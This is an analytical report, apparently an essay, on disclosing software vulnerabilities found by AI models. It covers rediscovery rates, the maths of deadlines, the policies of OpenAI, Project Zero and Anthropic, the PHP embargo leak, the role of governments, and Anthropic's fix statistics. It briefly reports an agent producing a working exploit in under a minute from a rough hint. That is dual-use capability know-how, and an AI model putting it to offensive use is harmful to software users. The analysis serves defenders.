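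The larger study also has faults. It lowered its first estimates because some of Chrome's duplicates were automatic reports from a single system, or repeat reports from one person. Some apparently independent finders may also have followed the same public hints, which would raise the figure. Other faults lower it. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. The focus on serious flaws probably lowers the rate too. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, duplicates made up 16.9% of the most severe class and 28.1% of the next.

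Neither study could detect cases where an attacker found a flaw and told nobody. A foreign intelligence service could have held half of the RAND group's vulnerabilities without changing the results. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency provides rare evidence of how often attackers find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. That is 20%, but the sample is small and may not represent the agency's full collection.

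### Turning a rate into a probability

Rates are hard to compare when one covers 90 days and another covers a year. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, a standard formula, which Rescorla also used, converts between them:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rate* × *time*)

Here *P* is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within the given time. With *rate* measured per year, the chance that nobody finds it on a given day is about 1 − *rate*/365. Multiplying these daily chances together gives the chance that nobody finds it over the whole period, which is very close to exp(−*rate* × *time*). Subtracting that from 1 gives *P*.

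The table applies the formula to both RAND estimates and to a much higher rate of two rediscoveries a year. The higher rate is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate for 2026. The 20% chance in the last column is the point at which reporting starts to reduce exposure if 80% of users update in time and everyone who rediscovers the vulnerability is an attacker.

| Rate per year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year | Time to reach 20% |
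|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 (RAND's yearly median) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 3.8 years |
| 0.145 (RAND's average lifetime) | 1.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.5 years |
| 2 (assumed) | 15.2% | 38.9% | 86.5% | 41 days |

At the historical rates, a vendor could take 90 days to fix a flaw with little risk that anyone else would find it first. If an evaluator never reports the flaw, others have longer to find it, because software often stays in use for years. Even at the lowest rate, the chance that someone else finds it passes 20% in under four years.

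The rate of rediscovery varies between flaws and over time. In the Android data, a second party had reported 13.9% of flaws after one month. At a constant rate, that would grow to 36% after three months, but the actual figure was 20.2%. The count stopped for many flaws once they were fixed, and others were probably harder to find. An average rate will therefore understate the risk in the first few weeks for a flaw that is easy to find.

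Evaluators who test models early have a head start, but the rate of rediscovery can also jump once comparable models reach the public. If an evaluator finds a flaw with an unreleased model and outsiders get an equally capable one six months later, the rate might be 0.1 a year before the release and 2 a year afterwards. The chance of rediscovery within the first year would then be 65%, compared with under 10% without the release.

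### Do models find the same flaws?

Rediscovery appears to be rising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and cites this as a reason for shortening the company's disclosure deadlines. Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers, so it is well placed to notice when someone else has already found the same flaw. But the announcement includes neither the rate nor any data, and some of the rise may come from more people reporting flaws in the same popular projects.

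In CyberGym's open search, GPT-5 also found four of GPT-4.1's seven new flaws. That is 57%, compared with 12.7% for the human and automated searchers of 2017. If the two models had drawn at random from a pool of 300 flaws, they would most likely have had none in common. An overlap of four would be expected from a pool of about 38, and 431 active projects very probably contain far more flaws than that. The models seem to have been more likely to find the same flaws than Rescorla's assumption of random order implies. However, seven flaws is a tiny sample, and both models came from OpenAI and had the same instructions. Models from different developers might overlap less.

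Maintainers receive multiple reports of the same vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he listed duplicates among the project's problems and attributed them to more than one person running the same tools. His slides don't include a count. Anthropic's public ledger of its own reports also includes duplicates.

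Duplicates of this kind show which flaws defenders find, and attackers may find different ones. People who report flaws to curl tend to run popular tools on a famous project, and many report whatever the tools flag. An attacker wants a flaw that works against a particular victim, and may spend weeks on obscure software that no volunteer has scanned. Stenberg also observes that new findings tend to be less serious, so duplicate reports may largely describe flaws that few attackers would use.

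The objection is weaker when attackers can get the same tools. Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when people found the same vulnerability with the same testing program, reasoning that attackers are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. The same reasoning applies to public models, and criminals have already used zero-days built with AI. The reasoning applies less well to an unreleased model, or to one that only an evaluator can run without safeguards.

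Duplicates among defenders also matter because, if another defender is going to report the flaw anyway, silence only postpones the public fix. Suppose that rediscovery is certain, that only one second finder in ten is an attacker, and that 80% of users update in time. If the evaluator reports the flaw, 20% of users are exposed. If the evaluator stays silent, there is a 90% chance that another defender's report will expose the same 20% and a 10% chance that an attacker will find the flaw first and expose everyone, so the expected share is 28%. When rediscovery is less than certain, silence becomes the worse choice once the chance of rediscovery passes 71%. The chance reaches that level after about seven and a half months at the assumed rate of two rediscoveries a year, and after more than eight years at the rate implied by RAND's average lifetime.

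Faster rediscovery also undermines Rescorla's argument from delay. In the pooled data, the average wait for rediscovery was about four years, long enough for discounting to matter. With an average wait of six months, the same calculation favours publishing if discovery by an attacker is only 2% to 6% worse than discovery by a defender, depending on the discount rate. Rescorla also advised finders to assume they were the first to know, because rediscovery was rare. If it is common, there is a fair chance that somebody else already knows about the flaw, and a fix might stop attacks that are under way.

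Evaluators can test how easy a particular flaw is to find instead of relying on an average. After confirming the flaw, they can give the same program to several cheap public models, without any hint, and count how often the models find it. If a free model finds it in three runs out of ten, other people can find it just as easily. If none of the models finds it, that is weaker evidence that others won't, because an attacker might search longer or give better instructions.

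## Who must be told, and how long they get to fix it

An evaluator who has confirmed a flaw can choose coordinated disclosure, full disclosure (publishing everything at once) or non-disclosure (telling nobody). Full disclosure warns users immediately and embarrasses a slow vendor, but it also gives attackers the details on the same day. Non-disclosure includes leaving a flaw in a folder of test logs as well as deliberately keeping it for use in attacks. Coordinated disclosure lies between the two, and the longer the deadline, the closer it is to non-disclosure. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never writing a patch.

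### What a deadline does to a vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the deadline as a choice by a public-minded body such as the coordination centre CERT/CC. The body sets a protected period in which only the vendor knows about the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, but users lose more the longer they wait, because attackers may find the flaw. The vendor bears only part of that loss, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best overall. A threat to publish makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

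A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that finishing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a 30-day patch costs $120,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $16,000 a day if it becomes public before there is a patch. They all install the patch at once, and the vendor bears a quarter of their losses. With no deadline, the vendor picks the *t* that minimises its own cost, in thousands of dollars:

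3,600/*t* + *t*/4

The vendor's cost is lowest when the patch takes 120 days. Counting the users' whole loss changes the second term to *t* and moves the minimum to 60 days. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs the vendor $4,000, so the vendor gains by shortening the work to 30 days, but no further. The vendor will therefore deliver exactly on any deadline between 30 and 120 days and miss any shorter one.

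| Publication | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (full disclosure) | Day 30 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $80,000 | $45,000 | $125,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Never | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

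In this example a 30-day deadline is no better than having none. AI could change that. The best deadline falls from 60 days to 30 if easier rediscovery raises the daily loss from a secret flaw to $4,000, or if models cut the cost of writing a patch to a quarter. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a compatible result with a different model, which includes a hacker, vendors and users. In that model, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply.

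The model fits companies better than volunteers. A volunteer who earns nothing from a program has no sales to lose and can't hire help, so a shorter deadline may lead to earlier publication without an earlier patch. In the table, that is the difference between losing $1,000 a day and losing $16,000 a day.

### Three sets of rules

OpenAI sets no deadline for fixes because, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), staff validate a finding and a security engineer reviews the report before it is sent privately to the vendor. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish, but it may publish without it if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor is unreachable or unlikely to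 act, or if OpenAI judges that the public interest requires it. Having no deadline is kind to maintainers, but they can't know how long they have, and without a date to check against, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept to its policy.

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team allows another 30 days for users to install the patch before it publishes the details. In a trial described by Willis (2025), the team also announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires. The announcement is for companies that build a component into their own products, such as a phone maker that uses another firm's chip. They often ship a fix long after the component's maker has finished it. Big Sleep,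 Google's AI vulnerability hunter, joined the trial. Project Zero has not followed the move to shorter windows. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, 90 days later.

Anthropic used to allow 90 days as well. For reports it makes from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the steps:

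1. A human security researcher normally confirms the finding. The report says that AI found the flaw and includes a candidate patch where possible.
2. If the maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. It used to wait 30 days.
3. A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches may get 14 more days on request.
4. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.
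5. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days from the start, with a possible 7 more.

The table applies each policy to the invented loan program from the first section, whose maintainer received a report on 8 May and released a patch on 12 June. It assumes a high-severity flaw and, in the last row, that Anthropic's new rules were already in force.

| Policy | Deadline for a fix | Full details published |
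|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Usually when the maintainer agrees |
| Project Zero | 6 August | 12 July |
| Anthropic, old rules | 6 August | 27 July |
| Anthropic, new rules | 7 June, or 21 June with an extension | 12 July |

The volunteer would have missed the new deadline by five days without an extension. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity, which gives maintainers a reason to understate it. If the volunteer had rated this flaw as medium, the deadline would have been 22 June.

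A deadline also works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. Anthropic acknowledges that it has left some serious flaws unpublished past the old 90-day limit. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before it publishes.

The new timelines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects that apply. This exemption is sensible for maintainers, since a deadline on unchecked findings would make them rush to investigate false alarms. But some of the findings will be real, and someone else's model can find those just as easily. An evaluator that copied the exemption could avoid all deadlines by never checking its findings, so it should set a time limit for its own review.

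### Whether a month is enough

Anthropic's reasons for the change are that rediscovery has risen and that models can now help write fixes. The flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, show how quickly a second party can find the same one. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that supplies secured builds of open-source software. He said that a researcher told Chainguard on 16 October 2026 that something was coming in PHP, and that the company found one of the flaws that same night with its own tools and a leading AI model given only a basic prompt. Chainguard knew there was something to find, which would have encouraged it to keep looking.

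The same case is also the best recent argument against a 30-day window. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from Wiz, the security company that reported the flaws:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 0 | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP's security team |
| 8 September | 15 | *Anthropic's new rules would call for an outside coordinator* |
| 21 September | 28 | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts on a coordinated fix |
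| 23 September | 30 | *Anthropic's new deadline would expire* |
| 7 October | 44 | *A 14-day extension would expire* |
| 21 October | 58 | PHP releases patches |

Applying the new rules strictly would have made critical flaws in PHP public two weeks before a patch existed, even with the extension. Anthropic could have made an exception, since its policy allows them for unusually complex repairs, and this one was complex. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an audit had already raised one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's developers feared that the possible fixes would break existing programs, create new ways to crash a server, or force changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The security team works by consensus and had few people who understood the code, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. Nobody knew at the time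 that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. A deadline might have made the team choose a fix sooner, but perhaps a worse one.

Other flaws are slow to fix for reasons no maintainer controls. Anthropic mentions flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and flaws in a shared technical standard, which affect every program that follows it. In these cases, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor.

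Even a simple fix now involves a long wait for a CVE number. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage. In comments that Willison quotes, he says that GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, used to assign a number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. That is most of a 30-day window, so rclone releases its fixes with the number still pending. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling anyone, but a large share of these projects would probably miss a 30-day deadline.

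Shorter deadlines make the most sense when the vendor has paid staff and can send updates directly to users. For volunteers, escalating to a coordinator earlier looks more useful than setting a shorter deadline. PHP took 28 days to acknowledge Wiz's report and another 30 to produce the fix. A coordinator who found the right person in the second week could have saved part of the first month without rushing the fix.

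### Secrets that leak before the fix

When a flaw affects several vendors, the finder usually asks them all to say nothing about it until an agreed date. This agreement, called an embargo, stops the first vendor with a fix from revealing the flaw before the others have fixed it.

An embargo is more likely to leak when more companies are part of it. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, a flaw shared with two companies stays secret 98% of the time, but one shared with 100 stays secret only 37% of the time. Close to 100 vendors were working under the PHP embargo, and news of the flaws got out a day before the planned release (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The person responsible hadn't known there was an embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

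The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published its fixed builds at 07:41 that morning. Lorenc says that several vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks, and that coordinated disclosure rules allow early release once there is evidence of them. Nils Adermann, who sits on the foundation's board, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes agrees with Adermann because someone is always probing, so an embargo that probing could end would never last. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, which fits either account.

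The dispute matters beyond PHP because Anthropic's seven-day rule also depends on whether attackers are using a flaw. An evaluator with a similar rule should say in advance whether failed attempts count as use. Attempts that closely match an unpublished flaw are strong evidence that attackers know about it, even if none has succeeded. They therefore seem a good enough reason to bring the date forward for everyone, though they are a weaker reason for one vendor to go first.

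Open-source projects face a further difficulty because they often write their fixes in public. In May 2026 the finder of Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, reported it under an embargo. Rants of a deranged squirrel's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) recounts how an outsider with no inside knowledge noticed the fix in the kernel's public code, worked out what it was for and, without breaking any promise, published a working exploit five days before the embargo ended.

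AI agents can now do this kind of watching. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, argues that embargoes no longer give maintainers time to fix a flaw, because an agent needs only a rough idea of where to look. Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. According to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a flaw in the library was reported on 11 August, the proposed fix was posted for public discussion on 14 August, and the corrected version was released on 20 August. Madhavapeddy's web server began to receive requests that matched the flaw about ten minutes after the fix was posted, six days before users could install the corrected version.

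Madhavapeddy also asked AI models to examine the affected code for that general type of problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, found several related flaws, and an agent produced a working exploit in under a minute. Madhavapeddy cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions and 7% without them.

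The case that an agent needs little information is strong, but the evidence about attackers is thinner. Automated scanners send requests of this common type to web servers all the time, so we can't tell from one server's log whether the proposed fix prompted these. Madhavapeddy also knew which code to give the agents from reading the private report, which contained more information than a true rumour would. The clue in this case was the fix itself, so the most direct remedy is to prepare fixes in private and release them on the day they become visible. Project Zero's early notices reveal much less, since they name a product but not the kind of flaw or its location. Willis was confident in 2025 that these notices wouldn't help attackers, but the Chainguard episode makes that less certain for a small program.

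Some maintainers would give up secrecy instead. In April 2026, a participant on Openwall's open-source security mailing list said that the flood of private reports was causing accidental embargo breaks, and that overworked developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services (Openwall, 2026). The participant discussed making some reports public on receipt, at least where other people were probably finding the same bugs with the same tools, so that more volunteers could help with the fix. In the earlier arithmetic, this raises the daily loss from $1,000 to $16,000. It is worthwhile only if attackers very probably have the flaw already, or if the extra help shortens the work enormously.

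### Who sends the report

A single finding may involve three organisations: the developer that supplies the model, the outside evaluator that runs the test, and the benchmark author that wrote the tasks. The published policies don't settle which of them has to report it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each cover flaws that the company itself discovers, but neither specifies what should happen when an outside evaluator finds a flaw using the company's model.

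The evaluator is the natural choice to report a vulnerability because it has the records of the run and the exact version of the software, and its staff can answer the maintainer's questions. A benchmark author may not know that the run took place. If a laboratory downloads CyberGym and one of its crashes still works on the newest version of a program, Wang and colleagues will hear about it only if the laboratory tells them. The developer may see more, but it would have to reconstruct what happened on someone else's machines.

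An evaluator that signs a confidentiality agreement may have no right to warn anyone about a flaw it finds, unless the agreement allows responsible disclosure. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose original terms kept findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with maintainers, regulators and the public, provided they disclosed responsibly.

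If all three organisations report, a volunteer gets three reports of the same flaw. It would be better for the contract to name one sender before the test starts, and to let a second party report the flaw if the first has sent nothing after, say, a week. The sender needn't be any of the three. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company pays outside security firms to check Claude's findings and notify maintainers. A small university group that publishes a benchmark could do the same.

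### When a government runs the test or receives the report

Some evaluators are government bodies, and a government may want to keep a flaw secret to use for spying. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board from many departments, which weighs the benefit of a fix against the flaw's value to intelligence, military and police work. The charter favours disclosure in most cases but lets the government withhold a flaw and reconsider each year. It also allows for agreements with outside partners that restrict what the government may disclose. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar process in 2018. Both documents predate the government bodies that now test AI models.

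A government may be both attacker and defender. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Pentagon has used Mythos to find and patch flaws in US government systems. The same searches could supply flaws for attacks on other countries that run the same software. But keeping a flaw secret is a bad idea if a model found it in a routine test, because other countries will soon have similar models and can find the same flaw and use it against the state's own citizens. A state evaluator could avoid most suspicion by promising to report every flaw from its capability tests to the maintainer by a fixed date, without an equities review. Developers could ask for that promise before handing over an unreleased model.

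Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before there is a patch. The rules also forbid researchers to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2023 Cary and Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, that flaws submitted under these rules also reach China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. An evaluator that reports a flaw to a vendor covered by these rules should assume that the Chinese government may learn of it within days. This is more a reason to send a good patch with the report than to withhold the report, since withholding it would leave the vendor's customers without a fix.

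From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that they learn attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An evaluator's fresh finding doesn't normally trigger this duty, because it falls on the manufacturer and covers only flaws under attack. From December 2027, the act also requires manufacturers that find a flaw in a component of their products to tell whoever maintains the component. An AI developer that sells software in Europe could come under that rule if its model found a flaw in a library the developer ships, but not if the flaw was in an unrelated program on a test machine.

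Finders can also report flaws to governments voluntarily. OpenAI's policy lets it share a flaw with national response teams, or with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, without the vendor's consent. This helps when a vendor doesn't answer, though each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. Financial regulators have also pressed for access to what Glasswing partners find, according to The Next Web.

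A regulator or a ministry may care less about one flaw than about a model's ability to find hundreds. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate channel for reporting such abilities. Congress would name a coordinator inside the US government to receive reports from developers and others who discovered dangerous capabilities, such as a new skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The law would require some of these reports, and others would be voluntary. The coordinator would pass important reports to groups of agencies that could act on them, ideally before the capability became public. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer finds a hacking capability before releasing a model, and the government uses the model to help secure critical infrastructure.

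O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead worried companies to report too much and overwhelm the coordinator. The proposal also built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Evaluators can still use its most useful idea without the order, which is that a capability report needn't identify any flaw. For example, an evaluator can tell a government that a model broke into four of ten current browsers and send the details of each flaw only to the people who maintain that browser.

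## How reports become fixes

The third premise is that reports lead to fixes. The largest public record of whether they do comes from Anthropic, which has used its models to search open-source software for flaws since November 2025. It publishes a dashboard that counts findings at each step and a ledger that lists them individually. Both cover Anthropic's searches of open-source software and leave out flaws that Project Glasswing partners found in their own products, although commentators treat them as the results of Glasswing.

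### Who does the work

Anthropic uses the term "candidate" for any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that its models find. Six outside security firms take candidates from a list, try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends maintainers some candidates without this check, for instance when the maintainers ask for everything. The table gives Anthropic's counts for 2 November 2026.

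| Step | Who does the work | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a flaw | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checking it | Outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirming that it is real | Outside firms | 6,009 |
| Reporting it after a check | Outside firms | 1,862 |
| Reporting it without that check | Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Replying to the report | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixing the flaw | Maintainers | 629 |

Most findings stall before reaching a maintainer. Between 26 August and 2 November, the models added 11,813 candidates, about 174 a day, while the firms reviewed 1,368, about 20 a day, going by the two sets of totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). At that pace, the firms would need about four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing more.

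The firms also confirm flaws faster than anyone reports them. Some of the confirmed flaws still unreported are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

Checking findings costs far more than searching for them. Stenberg quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, in which scanning a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes.

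Maintainers had replied to 71% of Anthropic's reports and fixed 12% of the reported flaws. A reply doesn't mean the maintainer agreed with the report. The share fixed had doubled since 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

Many reports are too recent for a fix, so the early ones make a fairer test. Suppose that all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May. Maintainers would then have fixed 39% of those flaws in more than five months. The true share must be lower, because some of the patches were for later reports. (It could be higher only if many of the 1,596 were duplicates, or if maintainers fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing.)

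In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity bugs Anthropic had reported. According to an article reposted on longform.social, Anthropic explained the low number by saying that the 90-day window had not yet closed, that it was probably missing some patches, that several maintainers were very short of time, and that some had asked it to slow down. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that bugs of that severity take about two weeks to fix on average.

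The 90-day window from 22 May closed in August, so it no longer explains the gap for the May reports. Missed patches could still explain part of it. The shortage of time looks like the most important reason. The two-week average doesn't contradict this, because maintainers probably fix the easy flaws first, and the average excludes flaws that are still waiting to be fixed.

### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes

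A much lower number has circulated widely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with 7,349 "made public" and 217 marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, puts the number of patched flaws at 629. Both counts date from 2 November, so later patching doesn't explain the difference. VulnCheck took its number from Anthropic's ledger, while EconoTimes used Anthropic's dashboard.

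Anthropic puts a hash in the ledger for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the finding's details. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed them. An outsider can therefore learn very little from most of the 7,349 entries that VulnCheck describes as public.

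The two pages nearly agree on how many flaws Anthropic has reported, but they disagree on how many of those flaws have a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the ledger down into 4,866 reported flaws, 217 fixed ones, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The reported and fixed flaws add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total.

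Delay probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic names the affected project in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes. When VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined the ledger in September, its 202 fixed entries covered 113 named projects, and the window had presumably closed for all of those entries. A flaw patched last week would appear in the dashboard's total but not yet as fixed in the ledger.

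Publication delay can't explain the whole gap between the dashboard and the ledger. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard's total was already 421 in early September. Anthropic's rules at the time generally called for publishing details 45 days after a patch, yet eight weeks later the ledger had only 217 fixed entries. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiles the ledger with AI and reviews it too little. Slow bookkeeping would also produce a gap, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches.

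VulnCheck's other evidence also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub's security notices, changes to the Linux kernel and the ledger, and found 442 CVE numbers for flaws credited to Anthropic. A CVE number doesn't prove that a fix exists, and a few findings have two numbers. But maintainers often publish a CVE number together with the fix, so the dashboard's 629 seems closer to the truth.

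Even that number is slightly ambiguous. Anthropic's dashboard page describes a patched flaw as one for which the maintainer has released a fix. Its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which could include code that users can't install yet.

VulnCheck divides the number of fixes by all 37,966 findings and gets 0.6%, which makes the result look worse because maintainers have never seen most of those findings. That figure measures the share of suspected vulnerabilities that get fixed. To measure how often reports lead to fixes, the right denominator is the 5,087 reports.

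VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and benefits from attention to gaps in other people's records, while Anthropic sells the models and benefits from impressive totals. Outsiders can check VulnCheck's count against the public ledger, but they can't yet check most of Anthropic's findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Maintainers have patched several hundred more flaws since then, but most of the ledger still lacks details.

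### What a true positive means

Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, the share of Claude's checked findings that the outside firms judged to be real. Maintainers' decisions don't affect this rate, so a finding counts even if somebody already reported the same bug, or if the maintainer will never fix it because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

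The rate was 91.4% in August and had risen by November, but the two percentages aren't comparable, so the rise doesn't show that the models improved. By August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, so they had rejected 432. By November the number of rejected findings had fallen to 367. New reviews can't reduce that number, so someone must have reversed earlier verdicts or removed rejected findings from the count, possibly for good reasons.

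VulnCheck tests Anthropic's true positive rate against how many findings Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates, and how maintainers judged the reports. It has no rate of its own. According to Anthropic, the duplicate label in the ledger means that Claude found the same bug twice. Anthropic withdraws a finding if it duplicates an issue that somebody else already knew about. Garrity therefore seems to misread the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed flaws while Anthropic held on to them.

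The duplicates are therefore poor evidence of rediscovery, but they still took up maintainers' time. Anthropic had sent out many of them before it noticed they were duplicates, and had to lower its totals in November. According to EconoTimes, it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, but the November total for direct reports was 3,225. If duplicates account for most of the difference, perhaps a third of the bulk reports were duplicates. Garrity gives a better example of rediscovery, 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

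The models also overrate severity. By May, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated as high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those checked. In September, Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers may understate severity to gain time, but the outside firms have no such motive. Inflated ratings do harm when volunteers drop other work to deal with them.

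### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

The curl project is a useful check because its maintainers publish their verdicts. It is also a hard test because curl is one of the most heavily examined programs. Garrity recounts that of Mythos's five findings in May, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

By November, curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. The maintainers had published 34 of them, with these results, according to VulnCheck:

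| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 6 | 18% |
| Not a vulnerability | 19 | 56% |
| Still to be assessed | 9 | 26% |

Among the 25 reports with a verdict, 24% described a vulnerability. If the nine without a verdict all do too, the share will be 44%. Both figures are far below Anthropic's 94.2%, but they don't directly contradict it, because Anthropic would count a report about an ordinary bug as a true positive, while curl would count it as a rejected vulnerability.

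A similar gap appears in tests of OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers unchecked findings. Professional testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. The testers saw only severe findings, from many projects, some of which had probably had much less scrutiny than curl. They also lacked the maintainers' knowledge of which behaviour is deliberate.

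Stenberg describes an earlier period when people sent AI-written reports about functions that did not exist, with invented crashes and debugging output. These reports were part of the reason curl ended its bug bounty in February 2026. By September there were few such worthless reports, and they were no longer the main problem. The typical report was well written and correct about the code, but often wrong about whether the mistake mattered for security.

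Better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer needs only minutes to reject a report of a crash in a function that doesn't exist, but has to work out whether a real mistake in the code helps an attacker. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report. Once maintainers confirm a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, so an evaluator helps a project like curl most by doing the assessment well.

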